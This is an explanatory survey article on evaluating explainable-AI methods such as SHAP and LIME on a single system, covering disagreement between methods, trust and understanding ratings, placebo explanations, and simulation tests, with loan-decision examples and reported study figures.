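# Comparing explanation methods within a single AI system: what subjective and objective measures can and cannot show

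## What is compared, and why on the same system?

Explainable AI is the part of machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. Many models, especially large neural networks, perform too many calculations for anyone to follow, so researchers have written separate procedures, called *explanation methods*, that take a finished model and produce an account of one of its outputs. Dozens of these methods exist, and the account may be a bar chart, a sentence, or the file of an earlier customer. A *within-system comparison* applies two or more methods to the same *system*, meaning the model together with the predictions or advice it gives to users, and then measures how well each explanation performs. Each version of the experiment, such as "prediction plus bar chart" or "prediction only", is called a *condition*.

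### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate how likely applicants are to default, and refuses anyone whose estimate is above 0.50. An applicant wants to borrow 15,000 euros. She earns 32,000 euros a year, missed two payments last year, started her current job eight months ago and has been a customer of the bank for nine years. The model's estimate for her is 0.70, compared with an average of 0.30 for all applicants, so the bank turns her down.

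A *feature attribution* gives each of these facts a number for its contribution to the estimate. SHAP, one of the two best-known methods of this kind, might give +0.22 for the missed payments, +0.13 for the size of the loan, +0.09 for income, +0.04 for the new job and −0.08 for the long history with the bank. The numbers add up to 0.40, exactly the distance from the average of 0.30 to her 0.70. They have to, because SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff among players. Start from the average estimate with every fact about the applicant hidden, reveal the facts one at a time, note how far the estimate moves as each arrives, and average that movement over every order in which the facts could arrive. In symbols, the share of feature *i* is

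$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the full set of features and *v(S)* is the model's average output when only the features in *S* are visible. Seven features make 128 possible sets. Twenty make more than a million, so practical versions such as KernelSHAP work from a sample.

LIME, the other well-known method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs each through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies nearest the original. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. Each LIME bar is a slope that shows how steeply the estimate changes, near this applicant, as a feature changes, although the two methods' bar charts can look alike. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that LIME's numbers therefore do not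 add up to the gap between prediction and baseline, which makes them hard to check for completeness, and that a new set of altered copies can produce a different explanation of the same case.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped a numerical feature, age, into bands and recorded how far the attribution for age shifted when the prediction shifted. The two shifts correlated at 0.42 to 0.76 for SHAP and at about 0.10 for LIME. LIME's weak correlation would be expected if the constant term in its formula absorbs changes in the overall level of the prediction. But LIME's attributions also had 2.5 to 4.6 times the spread of SHAP's for the same case, and the experiment could not determine whether this noise hid a real effect.

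Other feature attributions are gradient-based. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes how they work backwards through a neural network to find how sensitive the output is to each input. They therefore need access to the model's internals.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a similar application that would have succeeded, rather than listing contributions. For example, the bank would have approved an application with one missed payment and a loan of 11,000 euros. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) defines it as the smallest change to the inputs that produces a different prediction. An algorithm searches for that change and needs rules about what counts as a good one. Reasonable rules include altering few features, proposing only what the applicant can act on and describing a plausible person, but such rules often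 conflict. Stefanowski notes that even very similar algorithms return counterfactuals that differ significantly.

An *example-based explanation* shows a similar past case, such as a customer with an income of 34,000 euros and two missed payments who borrowed 14,000 and did not pay it back. A program finds the case by searching the model's training records for those closest to the applicant. The reader has to work out which similarities mattered.

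Finally, a written explanation might read: "We refused the loan mainly because you missed two payments last year and are asking for a large sum relative to your income." A programmer can produce such sentences with a template. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) propose an AI agent, built on a large language model, that rewords technical output to suit the reader's expertise. The sentence about missed payments may therefore be a SHAP chart put into words, so an experiment that compares "text" with "SHAP" may be comparing two presentations of the same information.

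### Disagreement about a single prediction

These accounts of the refusal are compatible, but two methods of the same kind can give incompatible ones. For instance, one chart may show the applicant's long history with the bank helping her while another shows it counting against her. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) named this problem and reported interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one pushed the prediction up or down. Differences in the raw numbers did not concern them, since 24 of the 25 thought that values from different methods were not directly comparable.

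The researchers built six scores from these answers. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. If SHAP's top three for the refused loan are missed payments, loan size and income, and LIME's are missed payments, income and new job, feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to have the same position in both lists. Only missed payments does, so rank agreement is 1/3. Sign agreement requires a shared feature to have the same direction in both explanations, and signed rank agreement requires the same direction and position. The last two scores compare how the explanations order a set of features the user picks. One uses rank correlation, and the other counts the pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

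Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based ones) to models trained on four datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features each, and another describes 1,000 German loan applicants by twenty. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in negatively correlated orders for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on the loan data, and on news text most pairs scored below 0.1 for rank agreement. Sampling noise probably explains little of this, because the researchers raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing, and for COMPAS they computed the Shapley values exactly.

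Explanation methods sometimes agree, however. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP both worked with patches of the image, and their feature agreement was 0.95. Two gradient-based methods that worked pixel by pixel on the same kind of image had a rank correlation of 0.001.

To see how people choose, the team showed conflicting pairs of explanations to 25 further participants, about half from universities and half from industry. Participants chose the KernelSHAP method in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in 7.0% of those that involved it. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently its paper had appeared. Nearly as many were that one explanation better fitted the participant's intuition. Choosing by intuition is a problem because people often consult an explanation to find out whether the model works the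 way they assume. Fourteen of the participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two suggested computing a score for how well each explanation matched the model.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes avoiding the choice by training the model so that the explanation methods agree about it, to an adjustable degree. This produces a different model, so a bank cannot use it to explain past decisions. Two methods can also agree and both be wrong, so someone still has to test them.

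### Three kinds of measure and three levels of realism

A *subjective measure* records what participants report. For example, a loan officer might read an explanation and rate from 1 to 7 how much she agrees with "I understand why the system refused this application" or "I trust this system".

A *behavioural measure* scores what the loan officer does. In *forward simulation*, she receives a new application and predicts the system's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, she predicts how the output would change if an input were different, for example if the applicant had missed no payments. Researchers can also record how accurate her own lending decisions are with the system's help, or her *reliance*, which is how often she follows its advice. Reliance is sometimes also called trust. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues,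 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, separates self-reported trust, measured by questionnaire, from observed trust, usually measured as the rate of agreement with the model. An officer who agrees with the model when it is wrong scores high on observed trust but makes worse decisions.

A *computed measure* needs no participants. For example, a researcher might replace the missed payments with a typical value, run the application through the model again and check whether the estimate falls about as much as the attribution implies. This tests *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the system does. The *objective* measures are the behavioural and computed ones.

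A study's conclusion can depend on which measure it uses. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), actionable explanations significantly raised users' scores on a task, but the closing questionnaire showed no significant difference between actionable explanations, empty ones and none at all.

Most of the field classifies its experiments by who takes part and in what task, using a scheme from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). *Application-grounded* evaluation tests real users on the real task, such as a bank's loan officers deciding on loans. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such experiments to include explanations written by people as a baseline. *Human-grounded* evaluation also involves people but simplifies the task, so that laypeople can judge invented loan applications. It costs less and allows larger samples, but the simplified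 task has to preserve whatever made the real one hard. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses computed measures as proxies for explanation quality, without human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most suitable for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated, for immature methods, and for cases where testing on people would be unethical.

The levels don't determine whether a measure is subjective. A study of professionals at a real bank can use a subjective satisfaction form, and a study of paid students can use an objective test of forward simulation.

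### The case for one shared system

LIME's score in one paper and SHAP's in another can differ because the papers used different models, even if the explanations made no difference. Suppose two experiments each give loan officers twenty applications. In the first, LIME explains a model that gets 18 of the applications right. In the second, SHAP explains a model that gets 14 right. Officers who follow every recommendation without reading any explanations will score 90% in the first experiment and 70% in the second, a 20-point gap due entirely to the models' accuracy.

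Ratings can be distorted in the same way. Rong and colleagues describe a study of image recognition in which users thought the system more capable when it had recognised the image. In another study in their survey, explanations of a self-driving car's behaviour raised trust in a simulation but not with real-world footage. In a third, explanations improved the performance of novices and lowered that of experts, so comparing a method tested on novices with one tested on experts could easily reverse the ranking. Subjective scales are also hard to compare across groups, because one group's 5 out of 7 need not mean the same as another's. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) argues that the literature's heavy use of satisfaction, trust and confidence ratings severely limits comparison between studies.

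*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) suggests that choosing studies whose models perform equally well would not solve the problem. Its experiments apply a single method, SHAP, to different models that agree in their predictions, and the attributions still differ. Two models can reject the same applicant based on different features, so SHAP explanations from two studies may have little in common even though the same software produced them.

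Using the same system removes these differences. Every condition has the same predictions, including the same errors, and an officer who ignores the explanations gets the same score in every condition. If scores still differ by more than chance allows, something that varies between the conditions caused the difference. Ideally only the explanation method varies, although some conditions turn out on inspection not to share a system.

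Comparing explanation methods on the same system does not show whether providing explanations is worthwhile. Rong and colleagues point out that when a study tests explanation methods only against each other, one will always win, but the overall benefit of explanations remains unknown. They therefore recommend including a condition without explanations, which allows researchers to check whether the winning method does better than the prediction alone.

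Each result from this design covers only one system. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and performance in the cells. Researchers could eventually use it to work out what makes a method suit a task. They expected the table to be expensive to produce, since each cell requires an evaluation in a real application. A within-system comparison fills a few cells in one row.

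### The precedents in recommender systems

Researchers on recommender systems were running such comparisons long before LIME and SHAP existed. In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) studied MovieLens, a website that predicts how much a person will like a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. They asked 78 of its users to imagine a free evening and showed them 21 recommendations, each with a different form of explanation. Users marked how likely they would be to see the film, from 1 to 7. A simple histogram of similar users' ratings of the film scored highest, with a mean of 5.25. A statement of how often MovieLens had been right for the user scored almost as high, and several of the more elaborate displays scored lower than no explanation.

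The 1-to-7 scale measured persuasion. A histogram that makes people want to see a film is good for the cinema, but it is good for the viewer only if they end up liking the film. In a second experiment, Herlocker and his co-authors tried to find out whether explanations led people to choose better films. About 86% of those who answered the exit survey wanted MovieLens to keep the explanations, but the data did not show that their choices had improved.

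Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, found a way to separate the two, using a book recommender and 34 participants. Each participant saw a single recommended book with three explanations in turn: a histogram of similar readers' ratings, a list of keywords from the book's description that matched the participant's tastes, and a list of the participant's own earlier ratings that most influenced the recommendation. The experimenters hid the title and author so that participants would not notice it was the same book. After each explanation, participants rated the book out of five. They then read its Amazon page and reviews, as a substitute for trying the book, and rated it again. On this view, a good explanation leads to the same rating before and after.

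With the keywords and the influential ratings, the average gap between people's first and later ratings was close to zero. With the histogram, people overrated the book by about three-quarters of a point, and their first ratings had practically no correlation with their later ones. So the type of explanation that had performed best in 2000 misled people in 2005. The sample was small, and reading reviews is a poor substitute for reading a book. But the book and the recommendation were the same under all three explanations, so neither can account for the difference in results.

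Researchers still run the older kind of study, which asks people which explanations they prefer. Stefanowski reports an online survey in which 148 people looked at pictures of animals, each with up to six visual explanations of how a neural network had recognised it, and picked the best one or two. A method called ProtoPNet scored 1,045 points, against 763 for ACE and 643 for RISE. ProtoPNet is itself a network design, so its explanations may not have come from the same system as the others. The survey did not test whether the preferred method helped people predict the network's mistakes.

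### How common each kind of measure is

Most research on explanations involves no users. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers with keywords for explainability or interpretability. Only 128 of them (0.7%) included a study with people. A search this broad must include many papers that did not aim to evaluate a method, and narrower counts are higher. Rong and colleagues cite a review in which about 20% of the projects that evaluated explanations used human subjects. By either count, computed measures are much more common than user studies, and Stefanowski still describes them as dominant in 2026.

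In studies with human participants, the balance between subjective and objective measures depends on what the reviewers count. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 papers published up to January 2024 and found 126 measurements of explainability. Of these, 113 fell into categories that rest mainly on self-report, and the other 13 were logs of behaviour, such as clicks on an explanation or time spent with it. Fourteen of the 113 concerned accuracy and fidelity, so in many of those cases researchers were collecting opinions on something they could have tested against the model. However, the tally understates how common behavioural measurement is, because it counts only measures of the explanation, not of how well people performed their task.

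Rong and colleagues did include task performance, and the 97 papers they reviewed, from conferences on machine learning and human-computer interaction, look more balanced. Twenty measured how well people and AI performed together. Participants reported whether they understood the model in 22 papers and were tested on their understanding in 25, but only nine papers used both measures.

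## What do ratings of trust and understandability show?

Ratings usually come from a short questionnaire at the end of a session, with several statements, called items, on each topic, such as trust. The researcher averages each participant's answers on a topic and compares the averages between conditions.

Many studies take their items from *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) or its earlier version, *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). Its Explanation Satisfaction Scale has seven statements, such as "This explanation of how the [tool] works has sufficient detail". Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how far users feel they sufficiently understand the system, and warn that a satisfied person's understanding may still be piecemeal or flawed. Their trust scale has eight statements, including "I am confident in the [tool]" and, scored in reverse, "I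 am wary of the [tool]".

Other studies ask a single question. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) had people choose one of five positions between "I distrust the model" and "I trust the model".

### Reliable and valid scales

A scale is *reliable* if it gives consistent results and *valid* if it measures what the researcher wants to measure. The usual statistic for reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely the answers to different items go together. In its standardised form, for *k* items whose average correlation with one another is $\bar r$, it is

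$$\alpha=\frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Two items that correlate at 0.5 give an alpha of 0.67, and eight such items give 0.89, because errors specific to individual items tend to cancel out. Alpha can't be calculated for a single item, so a researcher who uses one can't tell whether a rating reflects a settled attitude or a careless click. A high alpha doesn't make a scale valid, however, since eight rewordings of "I like this chart" would have a high alpha but measure trust in a lending system poorly.

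Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most widely used trust questionnaire, twelve items that Jian, Bisantz and Drury wrote for automation in 2000. They showed each of 1,485 Americans a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot, one performing well and the other making obvious mistakes. Jian and colleagues had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, but a statistical model with a single underlying quantity fitted the answers badly. A model that separated trust from distrust fitted better, although one fit index still missed its usual threshold. The two scores correlated at −0.70, so people with high trust usually, but not always, had low distrust. A loan officer might trust the system for salaried applicants and be wary of it for the self-employed, and a single averaged score would hide this.

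Both parts of the questionnaire were reliable, with alphas of 0.94 and 0.88. But Scharowski and colleagues changed only one word, "system" to "AI", and they caution that any rewording calls for a new check, which researchers rarely carry out. Their experiment also compared good systems with bad ones, so it doesn't establish that the scale can detect differences between explanations of a single system, as a within-system comparison requires.

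### Trust in what?

A loan officer's answer to the questionnaire item "I trust this" could reflect her view of the system, the particular decision or the explanation. The officer who handles the refused loan of 15,000 euros may trust the system in general because it has been right about most of her applicants, but doubt this refusal because she knows that the applicant missed the two payments while in hospital. She may also like the SHAP chart because she can read it in five seconds. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) recommends separating trust in a particular decision from trust in a type of AI or in AI generally.

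Published scales often mix trust in the explanation with trust in the system. Hoffman and colleagues describe their trust scale as a measure of trust in machine-generated explanations, yet its items are about the tool, including whether it works quickly and whether the respondent likes using it. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) adapted a questionnaire about trust in automation to be about the explanation instead, with items such as "The explanation provides security". The alphas were 0.73 for trust and 0.68 for distrust. The satisfaction scale in *Features of Explainability* (2022) has an eighth item, on whether the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the app". Strong agreement with this item is a favorable rating of the explanation, but it doesn't show how much the respondent trusts the app.

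The ambiguity of "trust" ratings matters more when the system is fixed. If a neater chart raises the score, participants may have changed their minds about the system, or they may just like the chart. It would help to ask them separately how many of the next 100 applications they expect the system to judge correctly, whether they think a particular refusal is right, and whether the chart is easy to read.

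### Why higher trust is not in itself better

Suppose the bank's system is right about 80 of every 100 applications. Officers who see SHAP charts expect it, on average, to get 90 of the next 100 right, and officers who see LIME charts expect 75. The system is equally reliable in both conditions, so the two averages can't both be right. The SHAP group trusts the system more, but its average is off by 10, while the LIME group's is off by 5.

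Psychologists call trust *calibrated* when it matches how trustworthy the system is. Trustworthiness depends on more than accuracy, for example on the system's purpose, but a fixed system's purpose is also fixed, so the argument doesn't depend on reducing trust to a percentage.

Ratings from 1 to 7 make the problem worse, because nobody knows whether 80% accuracy should correspond to a 5.1 or a 5.8. If two average ratings for the same system differ, the researcher can tell that they aren't both calibrated, but not which is closer to the right value. One item on the Hoffman trust scale reads "I can count on it to be correct all the time". A participant who knows that the system is wrong a fifth of the time should disagree, which lowers the trust score.

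The average expectation can match the system's performance even when every individual is wrong. If the system makes 80 correct decisions, and half the officers expect 60 while the other half expect 100, the average is exactly right but each officer is off by 20. Averages also hide whether people trust the right outputs. An officer who rates her trust at 6 for each of 15 correct decisions and at 2 for each of 5 wrong ones has an average of 5. A colleague who rates all 20 decisions at 5 has the same average, but those ratings don't distinguish correct decisions from wrong ones.

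People's trust in a system should depend on their evidence about it, and different explanations give them different evidence. Visser and colleagues point out that an explanation can support a prediction but can also reveal a fault that would otherwise go unnoticed. If the SHAP chart shows that an applicant's postcode drives the refusals, and the counterfactual explanation leaves it out, the officers who see the chart have good reason to trust the system less than those who see the counterfactual.

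An explanation can give someone good reason to trust a system less even when the system is good. For example, an officer might think a system is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time), so she should expect 75% accuracy. An explanation then shows her a strange factor of a kind that appears with 80% of poor systems and 20% of good ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is good falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and she should now expect 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66%. Both estimates are reasonable given what she knew at the time, but if the system is good, the second is further from the truth.

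Two different levels of trust in the same system can both be justified, although they can't both be accurate. Higher trust still isn't necessarily a success, because good evidence about a bad system should lower trust. To decide whether a change in trust is an improvement, a researcher needs to know how good the system is and whether the explanation describes it truthfully, and ratings don't show either.

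### A biased model that people trusted

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether the defendant will flee or reoffend if released on bail. The students objected most strongly to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates. It was 83% accurate and consisted of readable if-then rules, so they could show some participants the model itself.

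They also wrote three explanations of the model, again as if-then rules, and varied which of the four facts each one mentioned. Forty-one of the students then saw either the model or one explanation, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. In the table, fidelity is the share of cases where the explanation's rules give the same output as the model.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model enough to deploy it |
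|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only jail terms and missed court dates | 98.2% | 88% |

Because other facts in the data correlate with race, an explanation that leaves out race can imitate a model that uses it. If two facts always have the same value, a rule about one gives the same outputs as a rule about the other, so an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still name the wrong fact.

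The students reasoned sensibly. Their written comments show that they mostly looked for race and gender, and trusted the model when they found neither. They had different evidence and so reached different levels of trust, as the reply to the fixed-reliability argument allows. But the evidence misled most of those who trusted the model. Ranking the three explanations by trust would have put the one with only the two approved facts first.

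Only about ten students saw each version, so one answer moves a percentage by roughly ten points, but that can't account for the gap between 9% and 88%. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the explanations to mislead, so the experiment doesn't show how often SHAP or LIME would mislead people by accident. Six more students explored different explanations of the model with an interactive tool, and only one of them trusted the model.

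### Placebo explanations

The mere presence of an explanation might also affect ratings. A *placebo explanation* looks like an explanation but carries no useful information about the system. The idea comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found in 1978 that people would agree to a small inconvenience when given an excuse with almost no content.

Joe Shymanski, Jacob Brue and Sandip Sen of the University of Tulsa compared no explanations, placebo explanations and useful ones in two papers from November and December 2025. The papers describe separate experiments, with different tasks and recruitment platforms. In both, each participant saw only one condition. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the results concern the content of explanations, not the merits of explanation algorithms such as SHAP.

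The first experiment in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* taught two chess tactics to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. After a wrong move in practice, a program recommended a better one. One group read placebo explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", another read useful ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" for the same puzzle, and a third read none. Participants then solved up to five test puzzles without help, earning higher scores for using fewer moves and less time. The average score was 0.129 with useful explanations, 0.102 with placebos and 0.110 with none. Only the difference between useful and placebo explanations was statistically significant.

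The closing questionnaire asked about the practice session, the program and how helpful its explanations were. The groups' answers did not differ significantly, which the researchers took as support for their prediction that placebos would satisfy people as much as useful explanations. But with only 96 respondents, about 30 in each group, the questionnaire could easily have missed a real difference. The test scores have a weakness too, because the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts for being unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes.

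The second experiment, in *Beyond Satisfaction*, was larger, with 189 people from the platform Prolific in three groups of 63. They chose the age at which people in invented cases should start claiming Social Security, the American state pension, to receive the most over their lifetimes. A placebo explanation might read "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". The useful one gave the reason, that a person with a long lifespan gains from higher monthly payments. In the test, the average error was 2.52 years with useful explanations, 3.05 with placebos and 2.87 with none. People given useful explanations again made significantly smaller errors than those given placebos, but not than those given none (*p* = 0.07). They did earn larger bonuses than both other groups. The bonus shrank with each year of error and stopped at four years.

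This time the researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out a difference larger than a chosen size, here half a point on the seven-point scale. The ratings of satisfaction with the program were equivalent, though narrowly (*p* = 0.048). The data established neither a difference nor equivalence for satisfaction with the practice session or for the perceived power of the explanations. So the paper's claim that people found placebos just as satisfying holds for one of the three ratings. Placebos did not satisfy people more than no explanation did in either experiment, although the researchers had expected them to.

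Participants with smaller errors rated the practice session higher (a correlation of −0.39 between rating and error) and thought the explanations more powerful (−0.32), so the ratings were related to performance. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an earlier comparison of explanation methods, also produced a composite rating scale that correlated with people's performance. But a correlation across people doesn't mean that average ratings rank the methods correctly. People who do well may rate whatever they saw more highly, and in the pension experiment the useful explanations improved performance without a significant gain in any rating.

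### Feeling that one understands

Ratings of understanding have another problem, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People think they understand how a bicycle or a tide works until someone asks them to explain it. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same illusion in SHAP users. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default, and each cell was coloured by its SHAP value. Forty people took part under supervision and 107 online.

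Participants rated their understanding of the model several times on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features. The online group averaged 4.33 after seeing only the predictions and 4.75 after exploring the explanations. The average hardly changed after they wrote down how they thought the model worked (4.61) and then answered eight questions about what it would predict (4.63). After they saw their results, it dropped to 3.64, lower than before they had seen any explanation.

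They answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, and the supervised group 2.85. Guessing would yield about 1.9, so people had learned something, but less than they thought. The supervised group's ratings fell earlier, from 4.60 to 3.95, when they had to put their understanding into words. That group also spent more time on the task. A questionnaire given right after the explanations would have measured both groups when they were most confident.

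Chromik and colleagues tested one method and had no group that took the test without explanations, so their data can't show how much of the overconfidence came from SHAP. The online group was already fairly confident after seeing only predictions. Disappointment at a low score may also have contributed to the last drop.

Overconfidence seems to depend on what an explanation leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people given the explanations they found easier to understand did well on questions about what the explanation stated and badly on questions about what it left unspecified. A survey, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), cites a study in which AI novices gained less from explanations than experts did but were more prone to illusory satisfaction. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tests conversational guidance for users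 who draw conclusions about a whole model from explanations of single predictions.

Explanations can also improve people's tested understanding of a model without significantly changing how well they feel they understand it. Rong and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations that showed a model's inner workings had this effect.

### Saying and doing

Stated trust is also a weak predictor of what people do. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues trained 360 people to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones with the help of a model and its SHAP charts. Half could change a mushroom's features and see how the chart changed, while the other half saw a fixed chart. In the test, each person was shown 20 new mushrooms and, without seeing the model's prediction, could either decide alone or let the model decide. People lost points for mistakes, and their points affected their pay.

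Participants delegated 35% of the decisions. They were wrong in 44.8% of the cases they decided themselves, and the model was wrong in 19.7% of the cases they gave it. In the version with the heavier penalty, participants earned 15 points for a correct answer and lost 25 for a wrong one. At those error rates, they lost about 3 points per mushroom on average when they decided alone and gained about 7 when they delegated. Yet after the test, most participants reported that they tended to trust the model. How often a person had delegated was significantly related to their final trust rating, but by the paper's figures it accounted for only about 1% of the variation in those ratings.

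Neither satisfaction nor delegation differed significantly between the two kinds of chart. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues conclude that stated and demonstrated trust are different. Their measures aren't perfectly comparable, since one is a five-point question and the other is a proportion of decisions. Some people may also have wanted to try the task themselves, whatever they thought of the model. Still, a bank that chose an explanation method because officers said it made them trust the system would have little idea whether they would use the system more, let alone whether they would use it well.

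### What people can report

Ratings are the right measure for questions about people's opinions. Loan officers' willingness to accept a system depends partly on their attitudes, even when those attitudes rest on a misunderstanding. The bail experiment relied on law students' own reports because the researchers could not have calculated from the model which facts the students consider illegitimate. Similarly, only an applicant can report whether she feels the bank treated her fairly. Her feeling doesn't establish that it did, since the students found a biased model acceptable when its explanation left out race.

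Ratings can also show how much effort people think it takes to understand an explanation. Participants in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than feature importance and lacking in detail, although researchers often praise them as simple and brief. A designer would want to know that before showing counterfactuals to customers, even if people later score well on a test.

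Low ratings can also reveal faults in wording or layout. In the chess experiment, each time the program gave an explanation, everything on the screen except its latest messages blurred for a moment. Participants without explanations could make the right move sooner and with fewer interruptions. Shymanski and his co-authors suspect that participants who got explanations found this annoying, which might be why explanations didn't raise satisfaction. They suggest making the experience more similar across the groups.

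## Do people who see the explanations predict the system better?

A rating records how well the loan officer thinks she understands the system. Simulation tests check that belief by comparing her predictions of the system's outputs with its actual outputs.

### How the two tests work

In forward simulation, the officer studies some past applications together with the system's decisions. She then reads new applications and predicts which ones the system refused. Next she goes back to the applications she studied, now with an explanation beside each decision, and afterwards predicts the new ones again. The effect of the explanations is

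$$\Delta=\text{accuracy with explanations}-\text{accuracy without explanations}$$

If she predicts 10 of 16 decisions correctly the first time and 12 the second, her accuracy rises from 62.5% to 75%, so Δ is 12.5 percentage points. Some studies instead compare separate groups, with and without explanations.

In counterfactual simulation, the officer sees an application, such as the one for the refused loan of 15,000 euros, and the system's decision on it. She also sees an edited copy in which the applicant has missed no payments. She predicts the system's decision on the copy, first without an explanation of the original refusal and then with one. The explanation can be of any kind, including a SHAP chart. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed the harder task of finding an edit that would change the system's output.

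Both tests can make explanations look better than they are. The most obvious way is *answer leakage*, where the explanation reveals the output people are supposed to predict. For example, anyone who knows the bank's limit can infer the refusal from a SHAP chart that shows the refused loan's estimate of 0.70. Forward tests therefore need to use different cases for explanation and testing. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, name three earlier studies that used the same cases for both.

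A test also needs a baseline without explanations, because people learn a good deal from examples alone. It should also balance correct and incorrect outputs. If the bank's system is right 80% of the time, an officer who ignored the system but always knew which applicants would repay would predict 80% of its decisions correctly. If the researcher picks cases so that the system is wrong in half of them, the same officer scores 50%. Counterfactual tests need a similar balance between edits that change the output and edits that don't, or people can do well by repeating the original decision.

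Hase and Bansal add that participants should have to answer every question. If they can skip some, a method whose rules cover only a few cases will seem accurate.

### Five methods and 32 students

Hase and Bansal ran the first simulation tests with all of these safeguards. They trained one neural network to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, and another to judge from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared five explanation methods:

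- LIME.
- Anchor, which gives a rule under which the output will very probably stay the same, for example that the review contains the word "bittersweet".
- Decision Boundary, which shows a series of small edits that lead to the opposite output.
- Prototype, which shows the most similar case from a stored set and the features that make it similar.
- Composite, which combines the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Each worked with one method and one kind of data, and ten came back to try another combination. They gave 2,166 responses in total. Before seeing any explanations, they predicted about 63% of the outputs correctly on text and 71% on the census data. The table below gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the *p*-value in brackets. A *p*-value is the probability of a change at least this large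 if the explanations had no effect.

| Method | Text | Census table | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 (.834) | +11.25 (.014) | +5.70 (.197) | +5.25 (.309) |
| Anchor | +1.71 (.704) | +5.01 (.234) | +0.86 (.869) | +5.66 (.140) |
| Prototype | +3.68 (.421) | +1.68 (.711) | −2.64 (.566) | +9.53 (.032) |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 (.756) | +5.27 (.271) | −0.92 (.876) | +2.48 (.667) |
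| Composite | +3.80 (.486) | +0.33 (.952) | −2.07 (.618) | +7.36 (.122) |

Two of the 20 changes, LIME's on the census table and Prototype's in counterfactual tests, have *p*-values below the usual threshold of .05, and the paper reports these two as its clear improvements. But if all five methods were useless, 20 tests would still produce one such result on average. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, multiplies each *p*-value by the number of tests. The paper has two tables of ten tests each, one grouped by data and one by type of test. Correcting for the ten tests in each table raises LIME's *p*-value from .014 to .14 and Prototype's from .032 to .32. Correcting for all 20 raises them to .28 and .64.

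Correcting for 20 tests is probably too strict, because the two tables group the same responses in different ways. But correcting for only the five tests in a single column still gives p-values of .07 and .16, so neither result is statistically significant after correction. LIME could still be useful. The uncorrected 95% interval for its gain on the census table runs from about 2 to 20 points, and an experiment this small could easily miss a real effect.

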